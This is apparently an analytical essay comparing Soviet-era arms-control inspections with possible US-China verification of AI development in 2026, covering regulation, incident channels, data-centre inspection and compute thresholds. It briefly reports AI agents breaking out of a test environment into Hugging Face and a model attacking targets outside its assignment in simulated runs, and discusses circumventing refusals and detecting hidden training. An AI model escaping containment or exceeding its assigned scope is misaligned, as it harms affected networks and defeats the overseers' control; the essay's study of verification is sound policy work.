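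McDonnell concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, when they think long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. He was explaining cooperation in general, and the last condition does not easily explain why rivals accept inspection, because governments most want inspectors where cheating is easy to hide. The Limited Test Ban Treaty fits that condition well, since the parties left out underground tests, the one kind they could not reliably monitor from a distance.

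McDonnell also recommends that verification be intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence gathering. The 1976 protocol was an attempt to strike this balance. Because he was writing for American officials, McDonnell drew his cases from the history of American policy, so he too sees Moscow mainly from outside.

The evidence is weakest on Soviet motives. Much of it comes from American memoranda and telegrams, which record what Soviet diplomats said and how Americans interpreted it. The diplomats did not always know what their government was thinking. According to SIPRI, Soviet military delegates at the early SALT talks were reluctant to give their civilian colleagues details of the weapons under discussion. So even a complete record of what Soviet diplomats said would not show why the generals had agreed to inspection.

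Soviet records best document the fear of West Germany, which appears in a Politburo document and in the minutes of Brezhnev's arguments with the Romanians. For 1976, the evidence comes mostly from American sources and participants' later recollections. Fear of West Germany may look like the strongest motive partly because its surviving records are the best.

Soviet explanations written afterwards have a different problem. It suited Kokeyev and Androsov to describe the earlier agreements as nearly empty. If they had been defending the old policy, they could have cited the same treaties as proof that Moscow had always been reasonable about inspection.

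Observers at the time were no better at predicting from the record what Moscow would accept. In 1985 SIPRI judged the prospects for any system of inspection on demand to be "virtually nil" for the foreseeable future, citing legal, political and technical difficulties. The following year Moscow accepted inspections of its military exercises, with no right to refuse them.

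## What rival states let each other see of their AI work in 2026

No government is publicly known to have accepted inspection of its AI work by a rival state. Most of the outsiders who saw some of that work in 2026 were regulators, private evaluators or officials of friendly governments. In September the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but the agreement gives neither side a way to check what the other reports.

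### What governments can demand from firms

The European Union has some of the strongest powers on paper. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. Its officials can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a serious risk, they or independent experts they appoint can test the model. They can also ask for source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

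These powers also cover American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe, so European officials could test a Chinese model. But the firm would answer to them only because it sells there, and the Chinese state would not have agreed to anything. The Act's article on evaluations provides for access to the model but does not mention visits to the data centre where the firm trained it.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. It does not require them to admit an auditor. A New York law on the most advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027.

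Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### Evaluators whom the firms let in

Some firms have let outsiders in without being legally required to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation, which reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outsiders could hardly have learned this much without the company's records.

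Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Either company could presumably withdraw its promise easily.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs. Customers could not have run that test, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The British government therefore saw more of an American model than the American public could, but Britain is a US ally and OpenAI had agreed to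 the test.

### Joint testing among friends

Friendly governments have also tested models together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes examined two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. That November Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded a wider network of such institutes. China was not a founding member, although it has since set up its own AI safety body.

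In the network's joint exercises, several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compared results to learn whether their measurements agreed. They would need to know this before relying on one another's findings. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no government had to give another access to anything.

The United States has examined Chinese models without asking Beijing. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called, downloaded models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published and ran them on its own computers. Its report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), found them less secure than the American models it compared them with. This is close to verification by national technical means, because it did not require the host's permission. But a downloaded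 model shows only what a company chose to release, not what it is training now or what a military version can do.

China cannot do the same with the leading American models, because the developers keep them on their own servers. Chinese researchers can at most use the public versions, with the safeguards on.

### Two accounts of one agreement

According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Chinese government listed a bilateral AI dialogue among the results of Trump's visit in May 2026 but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS wrote its account.

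The two governments held the first dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman announced it at a briefing about tariffs and investment. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Neither account mentions engineers or weapons officials like those in the Soviet delegation of 1974.

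Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published separate descriptions of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would meet again "by November". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said that the next exchange would be "in November". Both governments promised a communication channel for incidents.

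The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not adopt it. Both sides evidently meant the same technology, so the difference matters little in itself, but it would matter more in an agreement with inspections, because inspectors need to know which systems the words cover.

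### How a warning would travel

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing breaks into an American hospital's network. For a warning from Beijing to be useful, the company would have to notice the break-in, and Chinese rules would have to require it to tell the government. Officials in Beijing would then have to judge the incident serious enough to pass on, and somebody in Washington would have to understand the message and know what to do with it.

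Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described much the same chain in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expected the channel to need technical staff. The United States still has far to go, because reports under California's rule go to the state government, not the federal government.

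Experts disagree somewhat about what should trigger a warning. Triolo suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government would have reason to report an accident, if only to prevent retaliation, but little reason to announce its own attack.

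In the hospital case, Washington could compare Beijing's warning with the traces left on the hospital's computers. If the same agent had escaped its controls but stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, Washington would have no such evidence and might never know that a warning was due. Governments can also neglect their duty to inform, as many have with their annual notices in Antarctica.

By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thought whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

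Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thought relations might not allow much more than September's modest results. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

### Positions on rules and on checking

Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks.

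Trump was more categorical on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that Xi chaired in Shenzhen. He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

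China says it wants international rules. In September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for upholding the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI while continuing dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

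None of these statements mentions inspection or verification. Beijing may support rules without supporting foreign inspectors, as Gromyko did in 1946. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation would seem to rule out an international inspectorate, but it less clearly rules out an arrangement between two governments, the kind he accepted for incidents.

Bessent came closest to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Under such an exchange, each government would still test only its own firms' models and decide how much to tell the other about the results. But officials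 who had compared methods would understand any results they received.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day of Trump's speech, and their governments again gave different accounts. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

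If Bessent's version is right, the new understanding covers more than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which kept humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new one is still vague. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

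Monitoring would be hard even with a clear rule. A satellite can photograph the damage from a missile, but the picture is the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to the command system or its records, which armies guard closely.

Disputes over technology also continued. Washington had recently tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with the easier issue could build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

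The AI dialogue was due to resume on 27 November. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the date and that their trade negotiators were preparing the meeting. On 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, and neither government is known to have published a result. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

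## Possible first inspections in AI, measured against the Soviet cases

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed inspecting the other's AI work. The detailed ideas come from researchers at universities, think tanks and small companies, who have written more about inspection methods than about how to get two rival governments to agree.

### Who is proposing what

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for joint research that would do a government the least harm. Such research might speed up AI everywhere, help a rival more than the government itself, reveal unrelated secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared procedures than on shared computing equipment or joint testing.

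*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country has described its declared computing accurately and has no undeclared computing elsewhere. Three of the methods are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the links between them, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three, which could start soon, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technical equipment.

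Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, with challenge inspections modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the nuclear inspectors' methods one by one for ideas that could apply to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centres, but expects an agency made up of American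 allies, without China.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes much less, saying the new dialogue between the two governments should remain an exchange of technical practice in which neither side trades concessions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

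Among Chinese scholars, Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants Chinese and American scientists to work out independent checks that would not expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks the two countries will find it hard to be open with each other about nuclear weapons and AI in the near term.

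### Joint tests of openly released models

American and Chinese officials could run the same tests on the same published model and compare results, as the network of friendly institutes did with Llama 3.1. Nobody would have to enter a company's offices, and the model itself would contain no secrets.

The testers would still reveal some of their own methods. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the tricks testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also improve it in everyday use. One example is telling a model to "think step by step", which some developers have since built into their products.

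Each government would learn whether it could rely on the other's measurements, but the benefit would be uneven. Nearly all the Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so the tests would mostly be of Chinese products.

The American position is also somewhat awkward. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, although Microsoft was offering a DeepSeek model to its customers, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*. American testers at a civilian agency might need an exemption from that order.

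### Investigating an incident together

If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would want to know whether anyone had ordered the break-in. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Much of the answer could be in the company's records. Investigators would want to see the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and how the company had set up the test. METR had to examine similar messages and files to explain the attack on Hugging Face.

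The same records would show Chinese investigators how an unreleased American model breaks into networks and which safeguards failed. The model might also have used weaknesses that American intelligence was exploiting. So this visit would reveal more than any other, though it would also be the most useful because it might prevent retaliation.

Inspection after an AI incident also has the fault that made Khrushchev's 1962 offer fail. Nobody can predict where an incident will happen, just as nobody can predict the location of a suspicious tremor. The next incident might begin in a military laboratory, so neither government could know beforehand what it was agreeing to show.

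The two sides could reduce the risk by listing in advance which records a company would hand over, perhaps to an outside investigator whom both accepted. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a step before that, in which the two sides would agree on a common definition of an AI incident and on rules for what information to share and with whom. This step would expose almost nothing, but it would not involve inspection.

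### A data centre built for visitors

Governments could also test inspection methods at a data centre used only for that purpose, which would contain nothing worth hiding.

Small versions already exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, meant to check a declared computation by rerunning parts of it. The startup Lucid Computing has set up a test cluster inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute's experts attack the equipment using a test plan Lucid does not see in advance. The two sides agreed the rules for publishing results before testing began. Lucid also lets qualified researchers use a site in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they promise to publish their findings,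 according to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. No Chinese government body is publicly known to have taken part in any of these projects.

Visitors would see chips, cables and meters, and would learn how well the meters detect cheating. One way to cheat is to secretly train a new model in a data centre that is declared to only answer users' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that H200 chips use, some made while training was hidden inside declared question-answering. At a trial site, one government's engineers could hide the training while the other's looked for it, and then they could swap roles.

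The main danger is that a government that helps design the inspection equipment might build in a way to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Engineers could borrow the idea of identical equipment sets from the 1976 protocol and let the host cut one set open.

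Amodo's model for a trial data centre is the Joint Verification Experiment, the Soviet and American yield measurements of 1988. But that experiment served two signed treaties, and a trial data centre would have no treaty to serve, which makes it harder to justify to a finance ministry. Bucknall and colleagues raise an option that could avoid this problem, a shared cluster for safety research that is also used to try out verification. Scientists would want the computing time regardless of the diplomacy, though someone would have to make sure they used it only for safety research.

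### Declared civil data centres

Under this option, inspectors would visit data centres the host had listed, much as the IAEA visited Soviet reactors from 1985. They could count and identify the chips, and compare the power supply and cabling with the host's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of people and leaves gaps between visits. A more thorough audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet practical.

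Counting chips does not show what they are computing. To show this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from pieces of data. Any change to the data produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the data.

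1. The device calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and ask about the data behind them.
4. The company loads that data into a secure cluster, which confirms the match and tests the data against the agreed rules. The inspectors see the result and never the data.

Both sides would have to trust the device, and the paper does not try to solve the problem of a hidden transmitter that bypasses it.

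Even without touching a computer, visitors might notice which chips a company uses, where they are vulnerable and what security systems protect them. Companies would also worry about trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that this concern led American drug companies to lobby in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and suggests visiting only the largest clusters.

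Each government would learn roughly how much computing its rival had declared, but nothing about undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and other means to find those.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

Both governments have reason to fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander put biological weapons on their short list of subjects for the dialogue. Testers would check whether a model refuses to help make a dangerous pathogen and how much effort it takes to get around the refusal.

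A good set of test questions about making a virus shows which steps matter, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise measure of a dangerous ability can guide somebody who is trying to develop it. A method for getting round a model's refusals might also work immediately on the other country's public models.

The two sides could avoid both problems by testing the safeguard on a harmless topic. One side's engineers could train a model to refuse questions about a subject such as brewing beer, using the same methods that make other models refuse questions about anthrax. The other side's testers would then try to get a beer recipe out of it. They would learn how strong the safeguard was without anyone handling dangerous biology.

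A stand-in would also avoid an argument about access. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that wanted to use its Claude Mythos model, and in July 2026 Washington was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. American testers would take a particular interest in China's open models, because users can modify such models and strip out their safeguards, and Beijing might suspect the testers of wanting to stop the models' release.

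Washington has shared safeguards with a rival before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

### The candidates compared

The table uses the conditions that best explain the Soviet agreements. It leaves out reciprocity, which negotiators could build into any of the five inspections, and limits on visits, which they would have to settle case by case. It also leaves out the condition that nobody expected a visit, because a right to inspect that nobody uses gives neither side practice.

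| | Little of military value to see | Away from home soil | Host knows beforehand what visitors will see | A gain both want | Worry about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of open models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small | Partly |
| Incident investigation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trial data centre | Yes | Yes, in a third country | Yes | Small | No |
| Declared civil data centres | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
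| Biological safeguards | Yes, with a stand-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Tests of biological safeguards are the best candidate for a first inspection, provided the testers use a stand-in. Bucknall and colleagues rated joint testing as one of the harder areas, but their objections mostly concern sensitive questions and access to real systems, both of which a stand-in avoids. The trial data centre is the second-best candidate. It exposes very little, but neither government badly needs it yet.

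Parity is the same for all five and hard to judge. Global Times cites a Stanford report that put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in a popular ranking in March 2026. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to hold talks. If the Soviet pattern holds, though, the attitude of the side that feels behind matters more, because that side has more to fear from inspectors.

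### A ladder for training runs

The 1976 protocol gave observers more rights as the planned yield of an explosion rose. An AI agreement could similarly give inspectors more rights as the computation used to train a model rises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses computation thresholds, as a proxy for whether a model is safe, which is harder to determine.

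The amount is simple to estimate:

operations = chips × top speed of one chip × share of top speed reached × seconds

An Nvidia H100, the chip usually used for comparison, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of these chips do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. A site with that many chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

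All the thresholds and notice periods below are illustrative. The two lower thresholds match figures that European and Californian law already use.

| Planned operations | What the host declares | What visitors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 30 days ahead: place, dates, number and type of chips. Afterwards: the actual total | Nothing on site |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 90 days ahead: the same, with plans of the power supply and cabling | Count chips and read meters, if both sides agree to a visit |
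| Above 10^27 | 180 days ahead: the same | Visit by right, install their own meters and network taps, receive hashes |

The 60-day run would need only a declaration. A run on 50,000 chips for 90 days would use about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so visitors could come by agreement. They would not need to know how efficiently the company used its chips, because 50,000 chips running at top speed for all 90 days can do no more than about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. An honest count of the chips would therefore show that the run had stayed below the highest step. The agreement would also have to specify which operations count, because chips work faster when they use less precise numbers.

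Group explosions also have an equivalent. Suppose a company trains one model at three sites, each with 100,000 chips running for 120 days. Each site does about 4 × 10^26 operations, which would allow visits only by agreement, but together they exceed 10^27. The rule would therefore have to count all computation that goes into the same model. In 1976 the negotiators could define a group by distance and time, but data centres that train a model together may be on different continents. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would have to look for the data passing between the sites.

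Much of the protection the 1976 treaty gave the host would carry over, including the rules on photographs and spare equipment. Visitors would have no access to weights, code or training data.

A fixed threshold like the 150-kiloton limit of 1976 would not carry over to AI, because a given amount of computation produces a better model every year as methods improve. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, for example, draws about one megawatt, no more than a large hospital.

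A government also needs a reason to accept the ladder. Moscow accepted observers because it hoped to dig a canal. The closest equivalent for Beijing is probably access to advanced American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how customers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then buy chips for data centres that accepted the ladder. Like the rights of 1976, the visits would run mostly in one direction.

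MacCarthy and Schonander reject this sort of exchange and want export controls kept out of the talks. If their view prevails, Beijing would seem to gain little from the ladder.

### Does the comparison with Antarctica hold?

Governments could open Antarctica to inspection because nobody had yet put weapons there, whereas companies and armies already use AI widely. The trial data centre is an attempt to create a similarly empty site, and it could give inspectors practice. But each government also learned from the Antarctic visits that the other had no missiles there, which it wanted to know. A visit to a trial data centre would not show what the rival was doing at home.

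Civil and military AI also use the same chips and often the same models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes computing power as far more dual-use than nuclear weapons material. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has nothing comparable, because researchers cannot yet identify a model's dangers from its inner workings in a way that all experts would accept.

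The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions also dealt with a dual-use device, and its negotiators limited the device's yield whatever its purpose. A computing threshold could work the same way, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was civil or military.

This reply is only a partial answer, because no instrument detects military data centres from a distance the way seismometers detect underground explosions. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and says the figure is probably too low because it misses Chinese facilities. A secret training site of that size would look like any of the others from outside.

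Governments could reduce the problem by keeping AI data centres away from military bases, as Harack and colleagues recommend, so that inspecting a data centre does not mean inspecting a base as well. They can do this now, before anyone agrees to inspections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of these researchers work, says more generally that verification may be reasonable for data about road traffic but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

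Model weights are much easier to copy than warheads. Inspectors might spend a month checking a declared training run, but their inspection could not prevent an officer from carrying the finished model to a command centre a few hours later. IAEA safeguards on Soviet reactors had the same limit, since Moscow could withdraw material after giving notice. A government would likewise learn from a ladder of inspections how large a rival's declared models were, but not who was using them. Hosts also fear inspectors more because weights are easy to copy, which is why the recent proposals give inspectors hashes and keep them away from the data.

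*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a further difficulty. Chips and data centres are the only part of AI with a noticeable physical presence, and research on better methods needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could miss the work that matters most for the next generation of models. The ladder does not try to cover research, so its usefulness would depend on the largest training runs still being worth watching, and that could stop being true.

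The Soviet record most strongly supports the objection about time. Moscow accepted inspection of its military exercises almost 27 years after the Antarctic Treaty, and AI will keep advancing during a delay that long. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the slowness of diplomacy compared with AI among the problems for any international body, and mentions a proposal to have an initial agency running by 2028.

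But Moscow did not spend most of those 27 years learning how to inspect, and once Gorbachev changed the policy, the missile treaty took less than three years. A similar change in Beijing or Washington could come quickly, perhaps after a serious accident. The earlier decades did produce tools, such as the cable method, that were ready when they were needed.

Engineers at Amodo and Lucid are working on the same principle, and do not need a treaty or a rival's permission to build meters and network taps. Chinese engineers could do the same. It would help if both groups used designs that either side could take apart and check.
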